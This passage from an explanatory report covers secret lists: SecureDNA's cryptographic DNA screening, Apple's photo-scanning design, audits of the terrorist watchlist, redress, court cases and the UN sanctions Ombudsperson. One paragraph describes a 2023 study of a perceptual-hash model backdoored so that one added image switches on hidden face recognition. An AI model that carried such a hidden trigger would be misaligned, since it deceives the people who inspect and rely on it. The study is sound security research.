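This reply is strongest for secrets that officials need to keep only briefly. If each of 80 holders has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the list in any year, the list has about a two-thirds chance of staying secret for six months, which is long enough for many investigations, but almost no chance of staying secret for ten years. If an entry has been on a widely shared list for that long, officials should assume that any hostile government interested in it already knows, and should ask what keeping it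 secret still achieves.

Dangerous DNA sequences need different treatment because they don't go out of date. A suspect may die, leave his group or move to another country, but a sequence that could make a virus more harmful can still do so decades after it leaks. Temporary secrecy can allow time to develop a vaccine or better screening. Beyond that, protection depends on giving the sequence to very few holders from the start and limiting what everyone else can learn by asking.

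## Cryptographic checks on a list that stays secret

Several cryptographic methods let a company check an order against a secret list without holding a copy of the list or showing the order to whoever runs the list. The better a method hides the list, the less outsiders can tell about its contents, so they also need proof that it is the list the responsible people approved. SecureDNA's system mainly hides the list and the order. Other designs, many of them for photographs, add proofs about the list itself.

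### How SecureDNA compares two secrets

SecureDNA hashes with a secret key because short windows are easy to guess. There are 4^30 possible windows of 30 letters, or about 1.15 billion billion, and a computing centre that tested a trillion a second could try them all in about 13 days. An attacker who tried only the genomes of known viruses would finish almost at once. But the company and the database operator can't both hold the key, because each could then decode the other's data.

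In the design by Baum and colleagues, only the separate key servers hold it, and a check has five steps:

1. The company's software cuts the order into windows and turns each window into a number.
2. It blinds each number by raising it to a random secret power, and sends the result to the key servers.
3. Each key server raises the blinded number to a power that depends on its share of the key, and sends back the answer.
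4. The company's software multiplies the answers together and removes the blinding.
5. It sends the result to the database server, which looks for an identical value among entries that curators have transformed in the same way.

Cryptographers call the calculation in steps 2 to 4 a distributed oblivious pseudorandom function. It is pseudorandom because its results look random to anyone without the key, although the same window always gives the same result. It is oblivious because the key servers learn neither the window nor the result, and distributed because no server holds the whole key.

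#### An example with small numbers

Suppose the key is 3 and there are three key servers, any two of which can do the calculation together. The key can be divided using a straight line that starts at height 3 and rises by 2 at each step. The line's heights at steps 1, 2 and 3 are 5, 7 and 9, and each server receives a different one as its share.

Two points determine a line, so servers 1 and 2 together could recover the key as 2 × 5 − 7 = 3. A single server can't, because its one point fits a line with any starting height. This method is called Shamir's secret sharing.

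If the servers worked out the key, somebody would know it. They avoid this by using their shares only as exponents. In this example, each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23, and each exponent by its remainder after division by 11. Suppose the window's number is 4.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The company blinds the number by squaring it | 4² | 16 |
| Server 1 uses the power 2 × 5 = 10 | 16^10 | 13 |
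| Server 2 uses the power −7, which is equivalent to 4 | 16^4 | 9 |
| The company multiplies the two answers | 13 × 9 = 117 | 2 |
| The company undoes the squaring with the power 6 | 2^6 = 64 | 18 |

Raising to the power 6 undoes the squaring because 2 × 6 = 12, which leaves 1 after division by 11. Anyone with the key could have calculated 4³ = 64 directly, which also leaves 18 after division by 23. The servers produced the same result without access to the 4 or the 18, and without assembling the key. If the database contains this window, its transformed entry is also 18, and the database server reports a match.

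In general, if M(x) is the number for window x, β the random blinding power and k the key, the company sends M(x)^β, the servers' answers multiply to M(x)^(βk), and removing β leaves

M(x)^k

The real system uses numbers so large that nobody has a practical way to work backwards from the result to the key.

#### Who could still learn something

Baum and colleagues illustrate the design with five key servers, any three of which are enough to run a check. Two can be offline without stopping DNA orders around the world. An attacker would have to break into three at about the same time, because the servers regularly replace their shares of the key with new ones that don't combine with the old. The servers also change the key itself, for example every two weeks.

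The database operator still learns the length of each order, may notice that two customers have ordered the same window, and can see which entries a dangerous order matches. A dishonest operator could also return wrong answers. The designers suggest running three copies of the database and accepting the majority answer, which would tolerate one bad copy.

The system could also search old orders. Companies could store hashes of past orders while trusted parties kept the old keys. After a catastrophe, those parties could release the keys so that investigators could look for a hazard nobody had listed at the time, which might help to trace an attacker. Releasing the keys would also let someone apply a new list to orders placed under an old one, so the rules for releasing them would matter as much as the rules for adding entries.

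Laboratories that work with listed hazards need a way to bypass the check. A biosafety officer can sign an exemption list of the sequences a laboratory may order, and the laboratory attaches this list to its order with a code from a security device. When such an order goes through, the system notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety authority and the institution's lawyers. A vaccine group can therefore get its DNA without the database operator judging whether the group is legitimate.

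Who could check the whole list is a harder question. The designers say that "by design, no one" knows all the hazards in readable form. They suggest that a future secret entry might be known only to the scientist who proposed it and one approved curator. Very few people could then leak the entry, but a mistake by the curator could stay in the database because nobody else would be able to notice it.

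### What an outside analysis of SecureDNA found

SecureDNA launched its system in late 2022. In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) gave the first detailed outside account of how securely the working software used cryptography. They studied version 1.0.8, which has about 64,000 lines of code. The written descriptions were too vague to analyse, so the researchers worked out from the code which messages the computers exchange. They then used a program to search every essentially different way the exchange could go, including those in which an attacker controls the network.

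Researchers found a flaw in the login procedure, though they did not break the cryptography. The procedure should have let a synthesis company and a server confirm each other's identity, but it confirmed only the server's, so the server could not be sure which company was asking.

This put the secrecy of the database at risk, but the blinding still protected the secrecy of customers' orders. If a company connected to a server that an attacker had taken over, the attacker could pose as that company to the honest servers and use its query allowance to learn some of the database's entries. Sherman and colleagues built a working demonstration but rated the risk as low, because an attacker would first have to compromise a server, SecureDNA's monitoring would probably detect the extra queries, and someone who controlled a server could do damage in simpler ways.

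Version 1.1.0 fixed the flaw by changing about five lines of code. Each side now signs a message that includes both sides' credentials and an identifier for the session, so an attacker can't reuse the signature in a different session. A well-known login protocol from 1978 had a similar flaw, which went unnoticed for 17 years.

The analysis also found that the database server did not firmly tie its answers to the queries. The software does not currently let a company reconnect within the same encrypted session. If it did, an attacker could swap one answer for another, and the company might make a dangerous sequence or refuse a harmless one. Version 1.1.0 added an optional mode in which the server signs its answer together with a hash of the query, which should remove the weakness if SecureDNA has implemented it properly.

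SecureDNA's team and its reviewers disagreed about how much the secrecy of the list matters. The team said secrecy was not very important, in part because most of the hazards are already public, and that it relied mainly on monitoring to catch people who probe the database. The reviewers, Sherman and colleagues, replied that a much simpler system would do if the list did not need to be secret. The team's view fits the 2024 database, which held only publicly known hazards, but the design also allows for secret entries, and the reviewers' view fits those.

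Part of the list still needs to be secret. A hazard can have far more working variants than a database can hold, so SecureDNA lists only a selection. An attacker who knew which variants were listed could order one that wasn't. SecureDNA periodically chooses new variants, which makes a stolen list of the old ones less useful. Changing the variants does not protect the original sequences, which stay the same.

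The monitoring software is secret, and the reviewers did not see it. They warned that good monitoring is expensive and hard to keep up for years, and that nobody can be sure SecureDNA will always follow its procedures as carefully as it may now. An early SecureDNA project page proposed another protection, which was to add decoy sequences that look like plausible threats but are not, so that someone who found a match would learn little. The list would then contain entries that did not meet its criteria, and scientists who worked on a decoy would need an exemption for harmless research.

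### Fixing a secret list with a hash tree

None of this lets an outsider check whether anybody approved the version of the database named in SecureDNA's signed statement, or whether the operator later changed it. A commitment, a published value that fixes the contents of a secret list, can provide evidence of a change. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) gives the two essential properties of a commitment: hiding, which means the value reveals nothing about the contents, and binding, which means the publisher can't later claim the value stood for different contents.

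A common way to commit to a list is a hash tree. Suppose a list has four entries whose hashes are 14, 33, 52 and 76. A toy rule for combining two neighbours is to square the left number, add three times the right number and keep the last three digits. Applying the rule to each pair, and then to the two results, gives a single number at the top, called the root:

```
              821
            /     \
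         295       932
        /   \     /   \
      14    33   52    76
```

The operator publishes the root, 821, and keeps everything else secret. If somebody later replaces the third entry, changing its hash from 52 to 53, the number above it becomes 37 and the root becomes 136. Anyone who wrote down 821 can see that the list has changed, but not how.

The operator can also prove that one entry is on the list without showing the others. To prove that the entry with hash 33 is on the list, the operator reveals it and the numbers 14 and 932. The checker combines 14 and 33 to get 295, then combines 295 and 932 to get 821. Doubling the list adds only one number to the proof, so a proof for one of GIFCT's 2.4 million hashes would need 22 numbers.

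A real system uses a hash function for which nobody can find two lists with the same root, as someone easily could with the toy rule. It also has to stop people from guessing entries. A name and birth date are easy to guess, so the operator can mix a long random number into each entry before hashing it.

The Threat Screening Center could use this method without publishing any names. If it published the root of the terrorist watchlist every day, a judge could later examine one person's record in private and confirm that it was on the list on a given date and that nobody had changed it since. The daily roots would not reveal why the person was listed or how many people were on the list.

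A dishonest operator could still show one root to an auditor and another to everyone else. Publishing each root in a transparency log, a public record that people can add to but can't secretly rewrite, makes this much harder. *zkSBOM* (2026) combines such a log with commitments to lists of software components, which companies often want to keep private. The same combination could work for a target list.

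### Approval, absence and late notice

Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, developed three ways for the public to check a system that searches for known images of child sexual abuse. The service in such a system does not learn about images that don't match, and users do not see the list. The checks cover who approved the list, whether a particular lawful image is on it, and whether users are eventually told about false matches. The protocols are practical and work with existing designs, but the researchers say that technology alone can't fully resolve doubts about the list or the software.

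#### Certification by outside groups

Several groups can inspect a list, calculate its root and sign the root. Users' software can then refuse any list that lacks enough signatures, such as three out of five. The operator can no longer add an entry alone, because a new entry changes the root and invalidates the old signatures.

The value of the signatures depends on what the groups examined. A group that receives only hashes can confirm that the list matches the one it was sent, but can't tell what the images show. Few organisations may lawfully view images of child abuse, so the public has few competent certifiers to choose from. SecureDNA's design aims for a database that nobody can read in full, so its certifiers would have to approve each entry as it came in.

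The groups also have to work independently. Suppose each of three groups overlooks one wrong entry in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one wrong entry in 1,000 gets past all three. If two of the groups trust the first instead of checking for themselves, one in ten still gets through, and the extra signatures raise confidence in the list without making it more accurate.

#### Proof that an item is absent

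A newspaper might want proof that a famous war photograph is not on a list of forbidden images. The hashes in the small tree above are in ascending order, so if the photograph's hash is 40, the operator can prove it is absent by showing that 33 and 52 are the second and third entries.

This simple proof reveals two neighbouring hashes, which may be enough for someone to guess the entries. It also works only if each item can have just one hash. If the operator mixed in a random number it chose, it could pick a different number for the photograph and "prove" that a listed item was absent. More advanced methods avoid both problems. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *zkSBOM* uses a version for sets, in which an operator commits to a set and then answers individual queries about it with proofs.

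Proving absence is harder with a perceptual hash, because an image can match an entry without being identical to it. The operator has to prove that no entry is close enough to the photograph to trigger a match. Every new version of the list needs a new proof.

An operator can't offer proofs of absence to everyone for every item. If it proved absence whenever it could, a refusal would reveal that the item was listed, and anyone could work out what was on the list by asking. A sensible arrangement would let newspapers, museums and civil-rights groups submit lawful material they feared a government might want to suppress. The proofs would then protect well-known political images much better than an unknown person's family photographs.

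#### Notice after a false match

Users who are never told about a wrong match will not know to complain, but telling users about matches immediately would make it easy to test whether something is on the list. Telling them months later avoids much of both problems and also lets the public count the errors.

Scheffler and colleagues designed their protocol so that users eventually receive notice of false matches. This could give an operator a reason to prevent them, since the operator knows they will come to light. But the notice covers only errors in matching. If an image is wrongly on the list and a user uploads that image, the match is technically correct, so the user receives no notice.

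### Apple's design for scanning photographs

In August 2021 Apple announced a system to find known images of child sexual abuse among the photos people store in iCloud. It postponed the system a month later after heavy criticism, and dropped it in 2022. The system remains the best-known attempt to build proofs about a secret list into a mass-market product.

American law prevented Apple from holding the images, so the company could not check the list itself. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) hashes the images and gives the hashes to companies in confidence (Boston University, *The Broken Promise of Apple's Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System*, 2021). In its security review of the system, Apple (2021) assumed that the list might contain other images, by mistake or because somebody had forced a child-safety organisation to add them.

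Its main protection was to accept only hashes that at least two organisations, in countries with different governments, had supplied independently. If one organisation's list were {A, B, C} and the other's {B, C, D}, phones would receive only B and C. A government that wanted to add a protest poster would have to get it onto a list in another country too.

Requiring an image to be on both organisations' lists can exclude known images. If each organisation had hashes for 80 per cent of the known images, and the gaps were unrelated, only 64 per cent would be on both lists. The rule also protects lawful images less if the organisations copy from each other. Suppose each wrongly lists one in 1,000 of the lawful images it reviews. If their errors were unrelated, both would wrongly list the same image one time in a million, but if one copied the other's list, the rate would stay at one in 1,000.

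The phone would compare each photograph with an encrypted copy of the list during the upload, but could not determine whether there was a match. It would attach an encrypted voucher to the photograph, and Apple's servers could open the matching vouchers only if an account had more than a set number of matches, initially 30. Apple's staff would then look at small copies of the matching photographs before reporting anyone.

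The threshold was meant to protect people from false matches. Apple found three false matches in a test on 100 million ordinary photographs, but assumed a much higher rate of one in a million when it chose the threshold. At that rate, a person with 100,000 photographs could expect 0.1 false matches, and reaching the threshold of 30 by chance would be almost impossible. This reasoning requires errors to be roughly independent, which might not hold for someone with hundreds of nearly identical pictures of the same scene.

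Apple also planned to publish the root hash of the encrypted list for each version of its operating system. Every phone in the world would receive the same list, and users could compare the published root with the one shown on their phones. Outside auditors could visit Apple to confirm that it had combined the organisations' lists correctly. They could confirm where the entries came from, but they could not check what the images showed because they would not see the images or the original hashes.

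### What the critics objected to

*Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), by 14 computer scientists and security experts, opposes all scanning on people's own devices. They object that it searches everything, without a warrant or suspicion of the individual. They also warn that once phones could search for one list, officials would have others ready, since Europol, the EU's police agency, already had a list of about 5,000 words about drugs and guns.

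One of the 14 was Ronald Rivest, who also helped to design SecureDNA. The two positions are compatible because the same kind of cryptography can be acceptable for DNA orders but not for phones. A company has to read a DNA order anyway to make the DNA, whereas a phone contains much of its owner's private life.

*Analyzing Cryptography in Context*, a study by Canetti, Ha and Kaptchuk for a 2026 security conference, sorts the objections to Apple's system into three groups. The first is that no technical barrier limited the system to child abuse images, so a government could press for other targets. The second is that a dishonest insider or a hacker could change the list. The third is that people could avoid detection by altering their pictures, and weaknesses in the perceptual hash could cause false matches.

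Apple answered the worry about a changed list with the published root. Critics considered this inadequate because Apple never specified the audits in detail, and because Apple's own software on the phone would calculate the root that users saw. Apple replied that independent researchers could inspect that software. Such inspection would have made secret changes riskier for Apple, but it is weaker than a mathematical guarantee. The two-country rule has a similar limit, since two allied governments could agree on what to add.

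The matching rule can also hide a second function. In 2023 Shubham Jain and colleagues at Imperial College London trained a perceptual hash that recognised copies of known images about as well as an ordinary one, but also recognised one chosen person's face 67 per cent of the time. Adding a single image to the list switched on the face recognition. That image could look like illegal material, so an inspector who viewed every image on the list would see nothing suspicious.

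A commitment to the list would not reveal this trick, because the hidden purpose is in the software that makes the hashes. The operator would have to commit to that software too, and someone independent would have to train or test it. Apple's threshold and human reviewers would have limited the harm, because the reviewers would have seen innocent pictures of a person's face. But this protection depended on the reviewers being honest and nobody changing the threshold.

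Canetti and colleagues also found a leak that years of public argument had missed. To save space, Apple keeps one encrypted copy of a file that several people have stored. Suppose Anna has a single matching photograph and Ben has the identical file among more than 30 matches. Once Apple's servers could open Ben's copy, Apple could see that Anna had the same picture, although it had promised to learn nothing about accounts below the threshold. Apple's matching protocol and SecureDNA's cryptography were both sound, and the problems came from how they fitted into the rest of each system.

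### Newer designs

SecureDNA's combination of exact matching and listed variants is impractical for photographs or computer programs, which people can alter in too many ways to list. *Half-Moon Cookie* (2026) describes a way to test whether a file's hash is within a chosen distance of any entry on a blocklist, while hiding the file from the list's operator and the list from the person checking. Its main example is potentially malicious software. The sender runs the check once, and recipients can confirm that it took place instead of repeating it.

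Designers must also choose what happens when a check on the list fails. In *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (2023), a user's device checks the current version of the list for valid signatures. If they are missing or wrong, the device treats the content as harmless. An operator who tampers with the list loses the ability to flag anything, and so has a strong incentive to keep the list valid.

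Letting DNA orders through when the check fails would be dangerous, because an attacker who could disrupt the signatures could then order anything. A synthesis company should instead hold orders until the check works again. Reliability therefore also matters for safety, since a long failure would stop legitimate research and tempt companies to switch the screening off. The right default during a failure depends on whether a missed match or a wrongful one does more harm.

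### Whether an entry belongs on the list

A commitment would have shown only that the harmless music video's two hashes had been in GIFCT's database all along, not that they were there by mistake. Certifiers would have caught the mistake if they had watched the video, but not if they had checked only that the hashes came from a member. A proof of absence would have helped if somebody had thought to request one for that video and the operator had been unable to provide it. Users who posted the video would have received no notice of a false match, because the video did match the listed hashes.

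These methods can establish that a list is unchanged, that several groups approved it, or that it does not contain a named item, but not that an entry deserves its place. Canetti and colleagues reached this limit when they modelled Apple's system step by step. They could describe exactly what honest software should do with a hash, but could not write a test for whether the administrator at NCMEC had chosen the right images. Whether a DNA sequence belongs on a list is partly a question of biology, which further experiments may settle. For a person on the terrorist watchlist, somebody has to read the file and decide whether the evidence supports a reasonable suspicion.

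## Independent audit, notice and appeal

A secret entry can come under review either because an auditor selects it or because the person it affects complains. Auditors can find mistakes that nobody has noticed, and complainants often know facts that are missing from the file.

### What an auditor needs

An auditor needs the written criteria, a random sample of entries and the evidence behind each one. Without the criteria, the auditor can only say whether an entry looks reasonable. If the operator picks the sample, it can choose its best entries. Without the evidence, an auditor of the terrorist watchlist would see only a name and a birth date, and an auditor of GIFCT's database would see only a string of digits. Someone must also have the power to publish the results and make the operator correct errors, or the operator can withhold the report or ignore it.

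The sample can be fairly small, but a clean result proves less than it seems to. If a share p of all entries is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen entries are all correct is

(1 − p)^n

If 1 per cent of the entries on a list are wrong, an auditor who checks 300 at random has about a 5 per cent chance (0.99^300) of finding no errors. An auditor who finds none can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. For a sample of n entries with no errors, this upper bound is approximately 3 ÷ n. GIFCT has 2.4 million hashes, so an error rate of 1 per cent would mean 24,000 wrong entries.

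| Entries checked, no errors found | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors still possible among 2.4 million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 24,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2,400 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 240 |

The bound depends on the number of entries checked and hardly at all on the length of the list, so a long list is relatively cheap to audit. If a reviewer needs half an hour per entry and costs $100 an hour, checking 300 entries costs $15,000 and checking 3,000 costs $150,000. The larger sum would be a serious expense for GIFCT, which spent about $216,000 on its database and incident response in 2025, but a trivial one for the FBI.

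Some entries can't be checked because GIFCT keeps hashes of files that its members have since deleted. Suppose 60 of the 300 sampled hashes have no surviving file. The auditor should count them separately, because dropping them and reporting only on the other 240 would hide the possibility that a fifth of the database, or some 480,000 hashes, can't be verified.

A simple random sample can also miss the entries that matter most. Americans make up about 0.5 per cent of the watchlist, so 300 random entries would include one or two of them. An auditor who wants to know how officials treat Americans has to draw a separate sample from that group.

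Deliberate abuse is even harder to catch by random sampling. If an official added ten political opponents to a list of 1.1 million people, a random sample of 300 would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of including even one of them. Random samples can measure carelessness, but to find abuse an auditor has to look where it is likely, for example at entries that one official added in a hurry, or at a sudden run of names from one protest movement. To find out who is missing from the list, the auditor has to start from investigators' files and check whether the suspects in them were listed.

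### Audits of the watchlist and of image databases

The US Justice Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog with access to the files, audited the terrorist watchlist in its first years. In 2007 the inspector general's auditors examined 105 records that had been through the Terrorist Screening Center's routine quality reviews and found that 38 per cent contained errors or inconsistencies that the Center's reviewers had missed. They also found 20 suspected terrorists whose records had not reached the officers who were supposed to screen for them.

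With a random sample of that size, the true error rate would probably lie between 29 and 47 per cent. The result covers only the kind of record the auditors tested, and it measures errors in records rather than wrongful listings. A misspelt name on a justified entry counts as an error, and may let a real suspect through.

Two years later, the inspector general started from the FBI's case files. In 15 per cent of 216 terrorism investigations, agents had failed to nominate a subject for the watchlist when FBI policy required it. They had also failed to remove people in 8 per cent of the closed cases reviewed, and had removed them late in 72 per cent. About 35 per cent of the entries that came from the FBI rested on cases that were out of date or not classed as terrorism. The Center has since changed its procedures, so these figures are historical, but they show that one agency can leave suspects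 off a list while keeping innocent people on it. No comparable error rate for today's watchlist is public.

The audits of child-abuse-image databases have had much better results. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children hired Concentrix, a business-services company, to review the material behind its hash list. According to results published in 2024, the reviewers examined 538,922 images and videos and found that 99.99 per cent met the definition in federal law, leaving around 50 that did not. The audit also answers an old objection to such lists, that nobody outside may lawfully look at the images.

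Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds images of child sexual abuse and gets them taken down, lets outside inspectors examine its hotline. A retired High Court judge, Sir Mark Hedley, has led the team. Such inspectors can test whether analysts apply the law consistently, but to measure a hash list's error rate, someone must also draw a sample from the list and count the errors.

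Child-protection reviewers have an easier judgment to make than the FBI's, so it doesn't follow that child-protection groups are simply more careful. Their reviewers can see all the evidence, and the legal test mostly concerns what the picture shows. A watchlist reviewer has to judge a person's intentions from reports by people who may be mistaken or lying. GIFCT's database falls in between, because its reviewers can watch the video, if it still exists, but have to decide whether it glorifies violence.

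GAO's recent work on the watchlist examined procedures and did not estimate an error rate. In a restricted report of March 2025, GAO made 24 recommendations to seven agencies, and each agency accepted those addressed to it. By August, the agencies had completed one. The open recommendations included that the National Counterterrorism Center review its nominations of Americans every year, and that the Threat Screening Center track whether it completes its regular reviews of Americans' records on time. Five months is a short time for a federal agency to act, but GAO can only follow up on its recommendations and cannot enforce them.

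### How a traveller complains

People who have trouble when they travel can apply to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP). Most applications have nothing to do with terrorism. GAO counted roughly 20,000 applications from US citizens, nationals and permanent residents from December 2021 to September 2023, and only 289 came from people who were on the watchlist or whom screeners had confused with someone on it.

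If an application concerns the watchlist, it goes to the Threat Screening Center, which consults the agency that nominated the person. The process has up to three stages.

| Stage | Who can use it | What the person learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inquiry | Any traveller | A letter, which may mention that officials have made any necessary changes; usually no word on whether the person is listed |
| 2. Request for more information | Americans on the No Fly List who were refused boarding | Confirmation of the listing and, where possible, reasons; a chance to send evidence |
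| 3. Appeal | The same group | A final decision by the head of the TSA, who can keep the person on the list, remove or downgrade them, or send the case back |

A foreign traveller therefore receives only the first letter, as does an American on the Selectee List, however often officers search her. The letter may include a redress number to enter when booking a flight, which helps if the trouble came from a shared name. The TSA also keeps a "Cleared List" of people it has previously mistaken for suspects, and border officers can set their computers to stop referring them for extra checks. These are good remedies for mistaken identity, but they don't help someone whose own entry is wrong.

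Very few people reach the later stages. In the same 22 months, nine Americans asked for more information about why they were on the No Fly List. Officials downgraded one of them, and the other eight cases were still open at the end of the period. One person appealed to the head of the TSA and stayed on the list. The agencies had set no overall deadline for dealing with watchlist complaints, and GAO's recommendation that they set one was also still open.

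#### What the figures mean

In 2022, 370 people complained because they believed they were on the watchlist, and nine of them were. This suggests that most people who suspect a secret listing are wrong. But about a third of the Americans who sought watchlist redress in fiscal 2023 had their records changed or removed. GAO found a similar share over a slightly longer period, with 88 removals and nine downgrades out of 289.

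The two sets of figures must cover different groups, since GAO's 289 cases include 268 people who were on the list, far more than nine a year. The first set also measures how often a suspicion of being listed is correct, while the second measures how often an entry remains after review.

Neither figure gives the error rate for the whole list. The 97 Americans whose status officials lowered or removed are about 1.6 per cent of the 6,000 or so on the list. That probably underestimates the share of bad entries, because most listed people never complain. A third is probably too high, because people with a weak case against them have more reason to complain. Reviewing 300 randomly chosen files would narrow the range more than another decade of complaints would.

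### What the courts have required

The second and third stages exist because of a lawsuit. Thirteen American citizens and permanent residents, some of them military veterans, could not board flights. When they complained, the government sent letters that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the No Fly List. In June 2014, in *Latif v. Holder*, a federal judge in Oregon ruled that this violated their right to due process. She held that the government had to tell them whether they were listed, give them reasons as far as national security allowed, and let them respond. That October, the government told seven of the 13 that they were not on the list.

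The government introduced the new procedure in 2015. Four of the remaining plaintiffs argued that it was still unfair, because officials withheld much of the evidence and offered no live hearing. In 2019 the federal appeals court for the western states upheld the procedure in the case, by then called *Kashem v. Barr*. The present system, which gives people partial reasons but no right to see the evidence, rests on that ruling.

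People elsewhere on the watchlist have had less success. In 2019 a judge in Virginia ruled for a group of Muslim Americans who complained of long searches and detentions at airports and borders. An appeals court reversed the decision in 2021 in *Elhady v. Kable* because it did not think such delays deprived travellers of a constitutionally protected liberty. Americans on the watchlist who can still fly are therefore not entitled to the explanation, however limited, that those barred from flying receive, even if officers hold them for hours on each trip.

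*FBI v. Fikre*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in March 2024, concerns how the government can end such a case. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, says that FBI agents told him in Sudan that he was on the No Fly List and offered to help remove him if he informed on members of his mosque in Oregon. He refused, and spent years abroad. He sued, and in 2016 the government took him off the list without explanation and asked the courts to dismiss his case. An official declared that Fikre would not go back on the list "based on the currently available information".

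The justices held that the declaration was not enough to end the lawsuit. It did not reveal why Fikre had been on the list, so he could not know whether attending the same mosque or making a similar trip would put him back on it. The Court did not decide whether listing him had been unlawful.

*Fikre* matters because a lawsuit often leads to a fresh look at the file. GAO describes an informal policy under which, if someone who has already complained sues, the Threat Screening Center gives the other agencies ten days to send updates that might affect the person's status. Ordinary complaints had no overall time limit, so suing can speed up a review. Before *Fikre*, the government could remove the plaintiff from the list and hope to avoid a ruling on how it had made the decision, but now it has to do more than remove them.

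The ruling in *Fikre* can let people continue their cases after the government removes them from the list, but it does not make those cases easier to win. Later in 2024 the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi followed the ruling and let one such man continue his case, then rejected his argument that Congress had never authorised the list.

### Whether to tell people whom officers keep searching

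The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's watchlist report, published on 23 January 2025, addressed the gap that the courts had left. Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul* credits the report with revealing some new information and recommending improvements. The majority of the board thought the government should tell Americans who are repeatedly selected for searches whether the watchlist is the reason, in part because such people could already infer their status. Beth Williams, the Republican member, objected that official confirmation would help terrorists evade detection.

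Passengers can estimate from repeated extra searches whether they are on the watchlist, which includes about one American in 57,000. Suppose an ordinary passenger has a 2 per cent chance of an extra search on any trip and a listed passenger is always searched. Each extra search then multiplies the odds that a passenger is listed by 50. After two searches in a row the odds are still about 23 to 1 against, after three they are about 2 to 1 in favour, and after four over 100 to 1 in favour.

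The 2 per cent figure is invented, and chance isn't the only other explanation for repeated searches. Someone who shares a suspect's name may also be searched on every trip. GAO's figures show 21 mistaken identities for 268 people who were really listed, or about one for every 13. Screeners also search people for reasons unrelated to the watchlist. A passenger who is searched every time can therefore be fairly confident of being listed, but not sure. The majority was right that confirmation would add little to what a guilty person knows, but it would be much more useful to an innocent person, who needs an official decision to challenge.

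That ground alone doesn't justify dismissing Williams's objection. Government documents cited by GAO warn that a person who learns of a listing may change their behaviour or destroy evidence, and that disclosure could expose the source of the information. A suspect who is 90 per cent sure he is listed may still hesitate to burn his papers and drop his contacts, and an official letter would remove the doubt.

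The objection is stronger against some forms of notice than others. If officials answered anybody who asked, a group planning an attack could have its members apply and then choose one who was not listed. If they answered only Americans with a record of repeated searches, a member who had not been searched could not apply, and the group would already have learned whether he was listed by sending him on three or four flights. Officials could also postpone an answer during an active investigation, provided that somebody outside the agency had to approve a long delay. With those limits, notice would probably help wrongly listed Americans more than it helped attackers, though nobody has tested this.

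The agencies also barred the board from printing some unclassified facts in its review. GAO even had to leave out the number of Americans on the watchlist, which the board had already published. Auditors have only limited power to publish when the agencies they audit can decide which unclassified findings are too sensitive to print.

#### What happened to the board

The board did not get the chance to press its recommendations. Two days before the board released the watchlist report, the White House told the three Democratic members to resign by the 23rd or face dismissal, but did not ask Williams to go. According to The Record, the board needs three members to start an inquiry or finalise a recommendation. With Williams alone, its staff could only continue work that the members had already approved.

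Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued in February 2025. President Trump had nominated both in 2018, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. A district judge ruled in May that the dismissals were unlawful and reinstated them. In July the federal appeals court in Washington suspended that ruling while it considered the government's appeal (D.C. Circuit, 2025). In October it put the case on hold pending the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a dispute over a member of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

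The Supreme Court has since sided with the president. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* summarises its ruling as giving presidents unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies. That makes the two men's position difficult, but their case was still undecided in mid-November 2026. *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the appeals court to rule for them. Four days later, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reported that a panel of that court was weighing removals from two little-known boards, presumably including this one.

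Meanwhile the board has continued with Williams as its only member. In April 2026 it published a report supporting Section 702, a law that lets the government collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. A critic told Nextgov that the board no longer had the independence or the several members that Congress had intended. Williams may well be right about Section 702, but there was no other member to read the same classified files and disagree with her in public. Such disagreement between her and the majority was part of what made the earlier report on the watchlist useful.

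### The United Nations list and its Ombudsperson

The UN Security Council's sanctions list for al-Qaeda and the Islamic State includes around 250 people and 90 organisations. GIFCT uses UN listings as one of its criteria, so a Security Council decision can affect what companies remove from the internet. The list is public because banks everywhere have to freeze the listed people's money, but the evidence for the listings is often secret.

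Any UN member state can propose a name by sending a statement of its case to a committee made up of all 15 Security Council members. If none of them objects within ten working days, the name goes on the list, and the committee publishes a short summary of the reasons. The proposing state can ask to stay anonymous. Each government on the committee can block a name, but it may have seen little of the intelligence behind the proposal and have no particular reason to ask for more.

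For years, removal worked by the same rule, so one government could keep a person on the list for ever. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, was among the first to challenge this successfully. The committee listed him in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets. He went to the EU's courts, which had no power over the Security Council but could review the European law that carried out its decision.

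In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice struck down that law as it applied to him, because nobody had told him the evidence against him or given him a fair chance to answer. The EU then sent him the UN's summary of reasons and froze his assets again. In a second judgment in 2013, the court held that a summary was not enough. The authorities had to show that at least one of the reasons was sufficiently detailed and supported by evidence, and they had produced no evidence. The judges could look at secret evidence in private, but if the authorities would not show it even to them, the court would decide without it.

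The first Kadi judgment left European governments unable to obey both the Security Council and their own court. In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson, an independent official to whom listed people can apply. The Ombudsperson spends about four months collecting information from governments, then discusses the case with the petitioner, often in person, and reports to the committee on whether there is still a "reasonable and credible basis" for the listing.

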